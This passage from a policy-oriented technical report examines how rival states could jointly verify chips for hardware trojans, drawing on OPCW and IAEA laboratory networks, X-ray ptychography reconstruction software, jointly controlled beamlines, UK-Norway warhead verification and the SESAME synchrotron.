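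In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals for 25 other laboratories to identify. The OPCW (2026) gave twelve of them an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. All the American, British, Chinese, Iranian and Russian laboratories that took part got an A. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it had not supplied enough data to support any of its identifications.

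The results also contain some evidence of shared failure. Nine of the 25 laboratories failed to support their finding of one chemical, while only two to four failed on each of the others. If the OPCW had picked two of the 25 at random, there would have been a 12 percent chance that neither could prove this chemical was present. An adversary designing a trojan would look for the equivalent in a chip, a change that most laboratories find difficult to detect. The OPCW may also make its laboratories more alike by helping them improve. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the laboratories exchange methods, and a twinning programme sends staff from one to train at another.

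Blind controls can cause political trouble even when the laboratories handle them correctly. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Two approved laboratories confirmed that the patients had been exposed to a toxic chemical, and another two found it in samples from the scene, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact part 2*.

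Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then named one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland, and said its analysis showed a different agent, BZ, along with a precursor (an ingredient for making BZ). He added that NATO countries had BZ in their arsenals and that Russia had never developed it, as PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the Director-General replied that OPCW staff had put the precursor in the control sample, where both laboratories had correctly found it.

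The OPCW does not give governments the laboratories' full reports, to protect the laboratories' identities, so other states had to rely largely on the OPCW's own account of the control. For chips, whoever prepares the controls could publish a cryptographic hash of their description before the scans and reveal the description afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that a suspicious feature was part of a control.

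Governments have also limited where samples may go. When the US Senate approved the Convention, it required that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. Two American laboratories have OPCW approval, so both analyses could take place within the country. A rival would then have to trust two laboratories that answer to the same government.

### How the IAEA's network does it

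Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wipe surfaces at nuclear sites with cotton cloths to look for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium. According to Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, staff relabel each sample to keep the analysis independent, and IAEA analysts then assign at least two laboratories to examine it in detail. In 2021 the inspectors collected more than 470 samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of them. The IAEA's network for nuclear and environmental samples had 26 laboratories, including some in China, Russia and the United States, according to a 2025 report by the agency.

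Laboratories receive blind controls among the real samples, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. They also take part in open comparisons. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) describes one involving 30 laboratories from around the world. Each received a carbon disc carrying thousands of uranium oxide particles about a micrometre across and had to measure the mix of uranium isotopes in ten of them. The organisers compared the answers with certified values but kept each laboratory's results confidential. The OPCW publishes laboratories' grades by name, which is more useful for persuading outsiders.

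The IAEA's relabelling would not work at synchrotrons, because a chip's wiring can reveal its designer and factory whatever the label says. But the laboratories would not need to know which chips were controls. Engineers could make a control by altering a chip with an ion beam, but it would be cheaper to leave the chip alone and give the laboratory a slightly altered reference design, as Levi and Aeppli's team did openly in its own test. This would show whether the laboratory noticed a real mismatch, although it would not expose a detector programmed to hide one particular trojan.

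Someone also has to keep the list of controls. The OPCW and the IAEA have their own staff for this, but two states acting alone have no such staff. If the owner kept the list, it could dismiss a genuine alarm by saying the chip was a control. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand would prevent this, as long as the states limited the number of chips on the list.

### The Flashbots protocol

Flashbots outlines a protocol for spreading chip inspections across many verifiers. It is for people who need to trust secure hardware that someone else operates, and it assumes an inspection method that leaves the chip usable. The protocol has four steps.

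1. Registration. The seller lists every chip in a public registry. Verifiers and buyers register too, and verifiers may have to put down a deposit.
2. Random assignment. A secure source of randomness decides which verifier receives which chip, so the manufacturer cannot send an altered one to a friendly verifier.
3. Checking. Verifiers publish signed reports. If one reports a trojan or a defect, a second verifier, also chosen at random, examines the chip. Some of the chips that passed go back for another inspection as well, which discourages verifiers from approving chips without looking.
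4. Random sale. Buyers receive chips at random, so the manufacturer cannot aim an altered chip at a particular customer.

Flashbots also suggests committing to the identities of some chips that should fail, then planting them. Whistleblowers could put down a deposit and nominate a chip for inspection.

With enough honest verifiers, the protocol is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. Flashbots does not work out the figures, but a simple version is easy to calculate. If cheating succeeds, it is worth *R* to the manufacturer, and if someone catches it, the manufacturer loses *C*. With a probability *q* of being caught, cheating pays only if

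$$R > \frac{q}{1-q}\,C$$

If the manufacturer has a 95 percent chance of being caught, cheating is worthwhile only when the reward is more than 19 times the penalty. Buyers can reach 95 percent by inspecting 299 chips from a batch with 1 percent altered, provided all the verifiers are honest. If half the verifiers are corrupt and approve everything, the chance falls to 78 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile once the reward is about 3.5 times the penalty. These calculations apply less well to a government, which might value a working trojan very highly and expect to talk its way out of an accusation.

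Two rival states would have to change the protocol. Choosing at random between Argonne and Huairou would send half the chips to a laboratory that the inspector does not trust, so random assignment needs a larger group of laboratories. The scanned chips would probably also be unusable afterwards. The states could still rescan some of the chips that passed and place the unscanned ones at random.

The protocol does not explain how to settle a contested finding. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from an earlier workshop, identifies two cases its participants could not resolve. In one, a verifier passes a chip that the manufacturer listed as containing a planted trojan. The verifier may have been careless, or the manufacturer may have listed a clean chip as an altered one. In the other, a verifier reports a trojan in a chip that is not on the list,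 and nobody can tell whether the report is true. The notes suggest doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount, but that would be difficult if the chip's design is secret.

The later protocol adds the second verifier and refers the dispute to a "governance mechanism", which Flashbots leaves as future work. Flashbots expects disputes to be very infrequent. But if a laboratory wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean chips, a sample of 299 would produce about 15 false alarms. For a 95 percent chance of no false alarms, the laboratory could wrongly flag only about one clean chip in 5,800.

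### Rules for disagreement

The states need to agree beforehand on what happens when one laboratory passes a chip and another does not. The table compares three rules, assuming, again only for illustration, that each laboratory misses 10 percent of altered chips and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones.

| Rule | Altered chip passes, independent mistakes | Altered chip passes, a fifth of misses shared | Clean chip fails, independent mistakes |
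|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two laboratories can fail the chip | 1% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Both laboratories must fail it | 19% | 17% | 0.25% |
| Two of three laboratories must fail it | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% |

A majority vote among three laboratories looks like the best compromise. The third laboratory can scan only the chips on which the other two disagree, and the verdicts will be the same as if it had scanned them all. It then has to scan fewer than one in ten of the clean chips.

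However, the table treats every wrong answer as an honest mistake. If either laboratory can fail a chip, the inspector's government can fail any chip by ordering its laboratory to report a trojan. If a chip fails only when both laboratories report a trojan, the owner's government can pass any chip by ordering its laboratory to report a match. A majority vote among three laboratories would prevent either government from forcing a result this way, but only if both states accept the third laboratory, which would probably be in a neutral country.

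A safer rule would treat any alarm as a reason to look again, not as a finding of guilt. The laboratory raising the alarm would have to say where the suspicious feature is and supply the raw data for it, much as the OPCW gives no credit for naming a chemical without enough evidence. The third laboratory could then scan only the disputed patch, which would reveal only a small piece of the design. Scanning a patch 40 micrometres wide would take 60 hours at the 2019 rate, or about an hour and a half if scanning became forty times faster.

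A feature that all three laboratories see could still be a harmless manufacturing fault. To check, they could image the same patch on several other chips from the batch. A speck of dust is unlikely to have damaged all of them in the same place, whereas a trojan in the masks would appear in every one. If only one chip has the feature, the laboratories would have to work out what the extra wiring does, because someone could have edited that chip individually.

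## Open reconstruction code and repeating the calculation from raw data

When two laboratories disagree about a patch of wiring, they can each reconstruct the image from the same raw data, without another scan. If the images match, a difference in their calculations does not explain the disagreement. Ptychography uses no lens to form the image, so every wire, and every gap where a wire might have been, is calculated. The Paul Scherrer Institute explains that for its 4-nanometre scan, a computer combined a large number of recordings, and the result depended heavily on the algorithm.

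### How the software arrives at an image

Reconstruction software repeats the same few steps, often over a thousand times for each viewing angle. Muriithi and colleagues set out the mathematics. At every step, somebody has to make choices that can change the image.

1. Guess. The software starts with an almost blank object and an estimate of the beam, often from an earlier measurement on the same instrument. The operator chooses how many components to split the beam into, because real X-ray beams are only partly coherent.
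2. Predict. The software calculates the pattern that this guess would produce at each scan position. The operator chooses whether to treat the sample as one thin sheet or as a stack of slices.
3. Compare. The software scores the mismatch between the predicted and recorded patterns. The operator chooses the formula, which depends on the kind of noise expected.
4. Correct. The software changes the object and the beam slightly to lower the score. The operator chooses the size of each change, how many patterns to use at a time, and whether the software may also adjust the recorded positions and the brightness of each pattern.
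5. Stop. The operator chooses when the image is good enough.

For a detector that counts photons, the usual score, leaving out a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j,\mathbf{q}} \left[\hat I_j(\mathbf{q}) - I_j(\mathbf{q})\,\log \hat I_j(\mathbf{q})\right]$$

where *I*<sub>j</sub> is the recorded pattern and *Î*<sub>j</sub> the predicted one. Suppose a pixel recorded 100 photons and the guess predicts 80. The slope of the score with respect to the prediction is 1 − 100/80 = −0.25, so a higher prediction would lower the score. The software works backwards through the Fourier transform to find which changes to the object would raise the prediction, and makes a small change in that direction. It does this for all the pixels together.

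Two images made without tampering can still differ in harmless ways. Doubling the reconstructed values for the beam and halving those for the object leaves their product unchanged, so every diffraction pattern stays the same. Shifting both sideways by the same amount also leaves the patterns unchanged. Analysts therefore have to match the images' brightness and position before subtracting one from the other.

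Other differences matter more because, in an image of a chip, blurring could hide a thin wire and spots could look like extra contacts. When Muriithi and colleagues ran four algorithms on data from their butterfly scale, one left repeated spots across the image and two blurred it. Their own method kept the most fine detail but also more noise. The running times ranged from 32 seconds to 70 minutes.

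Settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Du, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Pty-Chi*, reconstructed a glass pipette about 80 micrometres wide from 9,926 diffraction patterns. When the software processed the patterns in random groups, the image had a false halo outside the glass and stripes along its wall. Grouping neighbouring patterns reduced the halo slightly. The halo and stripes almost disappeared, but only when the software also carried over part of each correction to the next. The team could tell which image was best because they knew what a glass tube looks like, but an inspector would find it much harder to judge images of unfamiliar circuitry.

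A dishonest operator whose own chip contains a trojan could try hundreds of reconstruction settings and submit the image in which the trojan is faintest. An inspector who repeated the calculation with those settings would get the same image. The two states should therefore agree on the settings before the scan, perhaps by practising on a harmless chip. They could also agree on a rule for choosing them. *PtyRAD* (Lee, Zeltmann and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches for good settings automatically, though the states would still need to agree on what counts as good.

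### What open code and open data can expose

Code is open if anyone can read the program, and raw data are open if anyone can have the patterns and positions. A calculation is repeatable if the laboratory also provides the exact settings, software versions and starting random numbers. Code is independently written if other programmers worked from the published mathematics without copying the original program.

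| What the other side has | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open code only | A step in the published program that hides or adds features | An image made with a different program |
| Open raw data only | An edited image, if the other side has software of its own | A flaw in that software |
| A repeatable calculation | An image that the stated calculation did not produce | Settings chosen to mislead, and flaws in the shared program |
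| Independently written code | Flaws and backdoors in the original program | Mistakes that both programs make |

None of these measures detects raw data that were false from the start. If someone swapped the chip, altered the detector or simulated the patterns, correct software would still produce a false image. Repeating the calculation could even increase misplaced trust, because both states would get the same clean image and might take that as confirmation.

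Open data would protect an owner from some false accusations. If Washington reported a trojan after a scan at Argonne, Beijing could recompute the image with its own program and different settings. If the suspicious wire appeared in only one of ten reconstructions made in good faith, the accusation would look weak. Washington would have to hand over the raw data, but this wouldn't reveal the chip's design to Beijing, which already knows it. Owners would find it harder to give raw data to an inspector, because the data contain everything the images reveal.

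Two computers running the same code on the same raw data may not produce identical files, even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round off each result, and a graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits. The states would need to either force a fixed order, which would slow the calculation, or agree on how closely the images must match.

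### Data from the published chip scans

The Swiss and American team released 184.3 gigabytes of data from its 2019 laminography scans as PSI's *Nanolaminography dataset*, which is small enough to hand over on one disk. The data set consists of aligned projections, the two-dimensional images for each angle, which the team had already computed from the diffraction patterns. An outsider can use them to repeat the reconstruction of the three-dimensional image, but cannot check the ptychography that produced them.

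Each file has an MD5 checksum, a short hash that reveals accidental damage. Cryptographers have known for two decades how to make two different files with the same MD5 value, so an inspection would need a stronger hash.

The release from the 4-nanometre scan is much more complete. *X-ray Tomography of a Data Processing Chip at 4 nm Resolution* (Diaz, 2024) lists the raw diffraction data, the computed images at each stage, the final three-dimensional image and the code. The code matters because standard software would not have been enough, and Aidukas and colleagues needed new methods to handle the unstable beam and the limited depth over which the image stays sharp. With these files, a laboratory in Beijing could try to reproduce the most detailed X-ray image of a chip without asking anyone in Switzerland for help.

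Other laboratories publish similar packages. MAX IV in Sweden offers example scans with the raw data, scripts, intermediate results and a notebook that shows how to load them. A Diaz (2025) release from another Swiss experiment includes the scripts that processed the data during the scan. An inspector would want those scripts too, because a script tidied up for publication may differ from the one the operators used.

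### The main software packages

Lee and colleagues list 20 publicly available packages for ptychography with X-rays or electrons. The table shows some of the best-known ones, along with newer alternatives.

| Package | Developers | Built with |
|---|---|---|
| PtychoShelves | Paul Scherrer Institute, with modified versions maintained at Argonne and MIT | MATLAB |
| PtyPy | Enders, Thibault and later contributors | Python |
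| PyNX | Favre-Nicolin and colleagues | Python |
| Pty-Chi | Argonne | Python and PyTorch |
| PtyRAD | Cornell University | Python and PyTorch |
| phaser | MIT | Python, with a choice of numerical libraries |

PtychoShelves is the most relevant to chips because the Swiss group uses it. Its source code is public, but it runs in MATLAB, a commercial program from an American company. Users cannot read most of MATLAB's source code, so an inspector could examine every line of PtychoShelves and still not know exactly what the computer does. The Diaz release has the same limitation because its reconstruction code is also in MATLAB. The institute may not depend on MATLAB for much longer, since its servers also hold a copy of the Python package CDTools, last updated in September 2026.

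Argonne uses Pty-Chi for experiments at its beamlines, according to the Advanced Photon Source. Pty-Chi relies on Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch, which are both open. But public code does not always come with permission to change or redistribute it, so the two states would have to check the licence of each package and every library it uses, preferably before building an inspection around it.

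The packages are less independent than they look. Pty-Chi's version of one leading algorithm follows the PtychoShelves implementation, and a developer of Pty-Chi also maintains a modified version of PtychoShelves. Pty-Chi, PtyRAD and the new method from Muriithi and colleagues all use PyTorch. A flaw in PyTorch could therefore affect all three, a common-cause failure like one arising from a shared detector supplier. *PtyLab.m/py/jl* (2023) presents one toolbox in three programming languages. Comparing the three versions could reveal a bug in one of them but not a mistake in the mathematics they share. For an inspection, it would be better if Chinese and American programmers each wrote a program without seeing the other's.

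Published comparisons concentrate on speed. Lee and colleagues ran PtyRAD, PtychoShelves and a third package on the same simulated scan of a two-layer crystal, whose true structure they knew. PtyRAD took 26 seconds per pass through the data, while the others took 166 and 310 seconds, and its image matched the true structure at least as well. The team tried to find good settings for the other two packages, and published those settings and the exact software versions so that others can repeat the test. *phaser* (Gilgenbach, Zhu and LeBeau, 2025) reports a sixfold speedup over a modified version of PtychoShelves.

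Both of those tests were about electron microscopy. Muriithi and colleagues used X-rays, but on a test target, gold particles and a butterfly scale. An inspector would learn more from a test in which several programs reconstructed the same chip and somebody counted the small features each one missed. The public data from the 4-nanometre scan would be a good starting point. Until someone does this, a program's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Electron Ptychography* (2025), a review that lists many of these codes, cautions that the list does not measure their accuracy or validity.

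### Software that fills in what it expects

Neural networks are a harder problem for an inspector than ordinary reconstruction software. They can produce a convincing image from very little data because they are biased towards some kinds of image, and those might not include images of a chip with a trojan.

Even a network that has never been trained on other samples is biased towards certain kinds of image. Du and colleagues took a scan with 961 positions and kept only 20 of the patterns, which reduced the overlap between neighbouring spots to 12 percent. A standard algorithm produced nothing recognisable from these. The team then used a network to generate an image of the object from random noise, adjusting the network until the predicted patterns matched the recorded ones. The result was far from perfect, but it was much closer to the image from the full data. Networks of this type tend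 to produce smooth, simple images, which suited the sample, an etched test pattern with only two levels.

*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a chip. The team scanned the chip at the Swiss Light Source from 2,000 angles, with about 200 beam positions at each angle. Their network then reconstructed a block about 4.4 micrometres wide and 3.9 micrometres deep from only 125 of those angles. This would cut the total time for scanning and computing from 15.4 hours to 1.6, an attractive saving because scanning time is the main obstacle to inspecting chips.

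The team compared the network's result with a conventional reconstruction from all 2,000 angles by classifying every point in both images as metal or not metal and counting the points that differed. Tilting a flat chip leaves some directions unmeasured, which made the full reconstruction ambiguous in some layers, so the team left those layers out of the count. The network made fewer errors than a conventional method given the same 125 angles. It also showed some fine features more clearly than the full reconstruction did, although its brightness values no longer measured the material accurately.

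An error rate of this kind is little help in detecting trojans, because the network could erase an entire extra wire and the rate would barely change. At the resolution of the full reconstruction, the block contains about 3.7 million points. A wire three points wide, three high and 20 long would occupy 180 of them, or 0.005 percent.

The formula that Kang and colleagues minimised shows how this could happen. In simplified form, it is

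$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|H_n x - y_n\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here *x* is the three-dimensional image, *y*<sub>n</sub> is the measured projection at angle *n*, and *H*<sub>n</sub> calculates the projection that *x* would give. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring points, so it penalises clutter, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Including a small wire improves the total score only if the wire improves the match with the data by more than it adds to the penalty. The sum has one term per angle, so if *λ* stays the same, using 125 angles instead of 2,000 reduces the evidence for the wire to about a sixteenth but does not change the penalty for including it.

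The team also made the penalty 100 times stronger in the layers with coarse wiring than in those with fine wiring. This is sensible for an ordinary chip, but an adversary who knew the settings could hide a very thin wire among the coarse ones, where it would face the stronger penalty. This is an inference from the formula, and an experiment might show that the effect is small.

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Du and colleagues planted an unexpected circuit to see whether the software would erase it. The test by Levi and Aeppli's team does not settle this either, because they altered the design file and left the chip normal, so the software had nothing unusual to erase. A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could calculate how an extra wire would change the raw data from a real chip, add that change to the data, and make the wire smaller until it disappeared from each program's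 reconstruction.

Networks trained on other samples build stronger assumptions into the image. Ekmekci, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Generative and Physics-Based Models for Ptychographic Imaging with Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to show where an image reconstructed with such a network might be wrong. They trained a network to generate handwritten digits, and they simulated ptychography on objects made from digits. Their software then produced many images that fitted both the data and the patterns the network had learned from digits. They used the average of these images as the reconstruction and the spread at each point as a measure of uncertainty.

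At 5 percent overlap, the average closely resembled the true object, while a standard algorithm left severe artefacts. Across 100 test objects, points with a larger spread tended to have larger errors. An uncertainty map would therefore help an inspector decide which areas to rescan. But the method assumes that the network can generate the true object. If a network trained on normal chips could not generate a trojan, every image would leave it out. The images would then agree, and the map could wrongly show high confidence.

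More recent work does not remove the difficulty. *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (Vong, Henke and colleagues, 2026) used conventional reconstructions from Pty-Chi as the true answer for its experimental data, so any mistake in them would have counted as correct. Du and colleagues describe software that alternates between Pty-Chi and a generative image editor to remove artefacts. An inspector would want to know how the editor distinguishes an artefact from an unfamiliar circuit. *Autonomous Algorithm Discovery for Ptychography via Evolutionary LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to devise new reconstruction algorithms, which may be less of a problem because an inspector can at least read them.

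The safest use of a network would be to decide where to look. It could produce a quick image of a large area, and the inspector could then check any region that mattered with a conventional reconstruction from a full set of angles. The inspector should also calculate the patterns that the network's image implies and compare them with the raw data. A missing wire might show up as a mismatch in the few patterns that covered it, even if the image looked perfect.

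### Compilers, firmware and the comparison program

The program that compares the image with the reference design needs as much scrutiny as the reconstruction code, since a single altered threshold could make it report a mismatch as a match. It is also easier to duplicate, so the two states could each write a version and run both on the same image. The programs should list every difference they find before discarding any as harmless.

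The inspector has to check the compiled program as well as the source code, because the compiled program is what the computer runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The inspector can then check that the program on the facility's computer came from the code the inspector's engineers read. The download page for Pty-Chi lists hashes for the source code and for a ready-to-install version. Two people can use these to confirm that they have the same file, but not that the ready-to-install version came from the published source. Pty-Chi is only 170 kilobytes. Most of the code that runs is in PyTorch and the graphics processor's software, which the inspector would also have to check.

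Outsiders can't easily run Pty-Chi's tests because the test data are on an Argonne server and users have to ask the developers for access. For a shared inspection, both states should have the test data from the start.

A compromised compiler could also add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. One defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Engineers build the suspect compiler from its source code with each of the two compilers, then use each resulting copy to build the same source code again. If the build process is reproducible, the two final files should be identical. A difference would suggest that one of the original compilers had added something.

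It is simpler for each state to compile its own copy of the software and run it on computers it bought. A backdoor would then have to affect both copies in the same way to go unnoticed. If the images had to stay secret, both states' computers could sit in the sealed room and release only their verdicts.

Duplicate copies cannot check the firmware, the permanent software inside the detector and the stage controller, because it helps to create the raw data. Detector firmware may correct faulty pixels before any other computer receives the counts, and it could remove a feature in the same way. The stage controller could report a position that the beam never reached. Reconstruction software can often correct wrong positions, which helps with accidental errors but might also hide false readings. The inspector should therefore run the reconstruction with and without these corrections and investigate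 any unusually large ones. Its engineers would also need to read the firmware, compile it and load it into the equipment before the scan, while the owner's engineers watched.

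## Facilities operated jointly by the rival states

If engineers from both states load the firmware together, they are already operating part of the facility jointly, and they could share much more of the work. Arrangements could range from the owner's laboratory only letting the inspector's staff watch, to the two states building a beamline together inside a national laboratory, to a treaty-governed synchrotron that belongs to neither state. Nobody appears to have published a plan for rivals to image chips in any of these ways, so the table is an inference from how synchrotrons and arms inspections work.

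| Who controls | Observers in a national laboratory | Joint beamline in a national laboratory | Synchrotron owned by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The laboratory | Both states at the beamline, the laboratory at the ring | An international organisation |
| Maintenance | The laboratory | Both states for the beamline, the laboratory for the ring | The organisation |
| Computers | The laboratory | Both states, up to the cables leaving the room | The organisation, under rules the members agree |
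| Building between sessions | The laboratory | The laboratory, except for a room that neither state can enter alone | The organisation, on land in a host country |

Observers cost little and could start work soon. They could see whether technicians mounted the right chip and scanned the whole region, but they could not tell what the detector's firmware was doing. A beamline run jointly by both states would give them control of the equipment between the sample and the recorder, where an image is easiest to falsify. A synchrotron established by treaty would add control of the ring and the building, which matter less. It would also have its own employees, but each would still be a citizen of some country, often with family there.

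### A session under two-party control

Suppose the United States and China share a beamline at Argonne and want to scan a Chinese chip. Several parts of the scanning session have precedents in arms control, but how the other parts would work is inference.

1. Opening the room. An American and a Chinese officer each undo one of two locks, then compare the seals inside with photographs from the last session. New START's detectors stayed in a room that neither side could enter alone, and British and Norwegian inspectors checked seals against photographs.
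2. Choosing parts. Each side picks detector modules and computers at random from sealed spares, some to use and some to take home, as in the Los Alamos scheme.
3. Checking software. Engineers confirm that the installed programs match the agreed copies. Tolk notes that they can often do this without opening a sealed case.
4. Mounting. Both sides check the chip's fingerprint and watch technicians fix it to the stage. This is an inference from the risk of a swap.
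5. Scanning. The controller runs only while both sides' electronic keys are in place. If either side removes its key, the scan stops and the log records the time. Paired keys for a beamline are also an inference.
6. Recording. Both states receive a hash of each pattern as it arrives, and the raw data go into joint custody. Hashing is an inference, but the British and Norwegian teams did hold measurement data jointly until the host released them.
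7. Closing. Both sides watch the chip come off the stage, then seal the equipment and photograph the seals.

Spare parts would be easier to check if they were nearly identical. Tolk recommends buying enough processors and memory chips for the whole inspection regime at the start, from a single production lot if possible.

The two states would also have to agree who keeps the raw data. If the chip's owner accepts that the inspector will see the images, each state can simply take a copy. Otherwise, they could encrypt the data with a key *k* and split the key into two shares:

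$$k = k_A \oplus k_B$$

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ. If one share is completely random, neither share reveals anything about *k* without the other, so the states could only open the data together. But an owner with something to hide could destroy its share. The agreement could treat a missing share, like a refusal to turn up with the key, as a failed inspection.

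Shared locks create a safety problem too. Firefighters must be able to enter the room without waiting for a Chinese officer, so someone could use a false alarm to get in. After any emergency entry, the states would probably have to replace the detector and computers with the sealed spares.

### The UK-Norway work on warheads

Britain and Norway have tried out much of this procedure. In 2007 they began joint research on how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead without learning how it worked. According to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), this was the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The two countries are allies, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire a weapon, so they had a real secret to protect. Their work is therefore a closer comparison for rivals than British research with the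 United States, which relied on a 1958 agreement to exchange classified information (US Department of Energy, 2017).

The teams designed an information barrier together and built two prototypes, one in each country. A germanium detector measured gamma rays, and an electronic unit compared them with the declared material, showed a green or red light and deleted the data. Engineers used standard commercial parts and laid them out so that unauthorised changes would be easy to see.

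Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. After it, the inspector might still be able to examine every module except the one that had processed the data. Designers of an X-ray beamline could copy this by storing all the data only in the recorder, so that the inspector could examine the detector and stage after a scan. They would first have to show that neither had any memory that might hold part of an image.

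In June 2009 the teams used the prototypes in an exercise in Norway. They swapped roles: the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The weapon was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. The barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that they had followed the object through dismantlement.

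The exercise did not test the barrier against cheating, because the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. It also exposed some practical failures:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal satisfactorily.
- The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so a few had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
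- Covers over secret tools could have hidden radioactive material.
- Nothing the inspectors did could prove that the object was the declared weapon in the first place.

The last of these resembles the problem of a backdoor in the reference design, which even a perfect session would not reveal.

A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norwegians acted as inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts had instructions to put security first and help only when asked. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no building plans, and ambiguous language left them confused about what the storage facility was for. The hosts would not discuss how the weapon container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would work on it. Fire and explosives rules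 cut their time in the building, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

In 2012 the teams tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and afterwards they modified it to improve its accuracy. They also wrote its software both in a high-level language and in the processor's own low-level instructions, to learn which was easier to authenticate. By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool and expected difficulties in using it operationally. Two friendly countries had therefore worked for eight years without producing a finished instrument, and an X-ray beamline is far more complicated.

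Later researchers have tried having different parties supply different parts of the equipment instead of designing all of it together. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host provide the hardware that handles secret data, with the firmware supplied separately. On a beamline, one state might build the recorder and the other write its firmware, but each would still need to check the other's part.

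Confidence can also be fragile between close allies. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence could be disrupted. Norway and the United Kingdom conclude that a good inspection system must produce high confidence however little the states trust each other. The Norwegian and British exercises could not fully test this because neither team had a reason to want the inspection to fail.

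### SESAME

Hostile states share an X-ray source at SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran does not recognise Israel, and Middle East Eye reports that Turkey and Cyprus have no diplomatic relations either. An intergovernmental organisation runs the laboratory under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. The members govern it through a council, following the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Israelis and Iranians have both served as vice-presidents of the council.

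SESAME received its first users in 2018, 23 years after Egyptian and Israeli officials endorsed scientific cooperation at a meeting. Germany had offered an old synchrotron for parts in 1997. Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017) puts the investment up to 2017 at roughly $90 million and the running costs at $5 million to $6 million a year. Jordan provided the site, paid for the building and promised access to scientists from anywhere in the world. According to Herwig Schopper, the first chair of SESAME's council, no other country could have met those conditions.

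Money has been a constant problem. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million towards construction, which persuaded the European Union and Italy to contribute. Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) report in *SESAME* that Iran had still not managed to pay by 2025, and Pakistan was inclined to leave. The laboratory has stayed open even though some members have left. CERN Courier listed Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates among the nine founders, but neither is a member now. In September 2026 Germany became the first associate member, the Jordanian news site Khaberni reported.

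Working at SESAME has carried personal risks. Middle East Eye reports the assassination of two Iranian scientists who had worked on the project. Politics has also caused smaller difficulties. When Iran wanted to host a SESAME meeting, the Israeli participants helped by saying they would not apply to attend.

Israel and Iran have both remained members of SESAME through open war with each other. They fought for 12 days in June 2025, and Physics World reports damage to research institutions on both sides. A US-Israeli offensive against Iran began in late February 2026, and by May Iranian authorities said it had hit more than 30 universities, according to *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). The SESAME council still met in Grenoble that month, and ESRF (2026) still listed both countries as members. Being listed does not show that Iranian and Israeli scientists could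 work side by side, as a joint inspection would require.

Work at SESAME is also less sensitive than a chip inspection would be. Its scientists study batteries, pollution and ancient teeth, and they want to publish their results. No member has to rely on another's measurements for its own security.

SESAME's present beamlines could not check a modern chip. Lausi and colleagues describe five in operation, none of which does ptychography. The closest is BEATS, a tomography beamline (Iori, Alzu'bi and colleagues, 2024). It converts X-rays into visible light and magnifies the image with ordinary optics, which cannot resolve much below half a micrometre. BEATS might therefore reveal faults in a chip's package, but it could not distinguish wires tens of nanometres apart.

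SESAME could add a ptychography beamline, but the ring is poorly suited to one. A ring's emittance, *ε*, measures how widely its electrons spread in position and direction, and a smaller emittance gives a more coherent beam. For X-rays of wavelength *λ*, the coherent share in the horizontal direction is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{4\pi\varepsilon}$$

SESAME's emittance is 26 nanometre-radians, so the coherent share of its beam is about 0.06 percent at a wavelength of 0.2 nanometres. The old Swiss Light Source, where the 2019 scan took 60 hours, had an emittance of about 5.5 nanometre-radians. If the rings were otherwise equal, the same scan would take about 12 days at SESAME.

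SESAME's next beamline may be more useful as a precedent for ownership than for imaging. A Turkish consortium funds and operates it, and will reserve part of the beamtime for Turkish users. One group of members can therefore control a beamline at a synchrotron while the organisation runs the ring. Two rival states could ask for similar terms, with a room that opens only when both are present.

### Russia at the European Synchrotron and CERN

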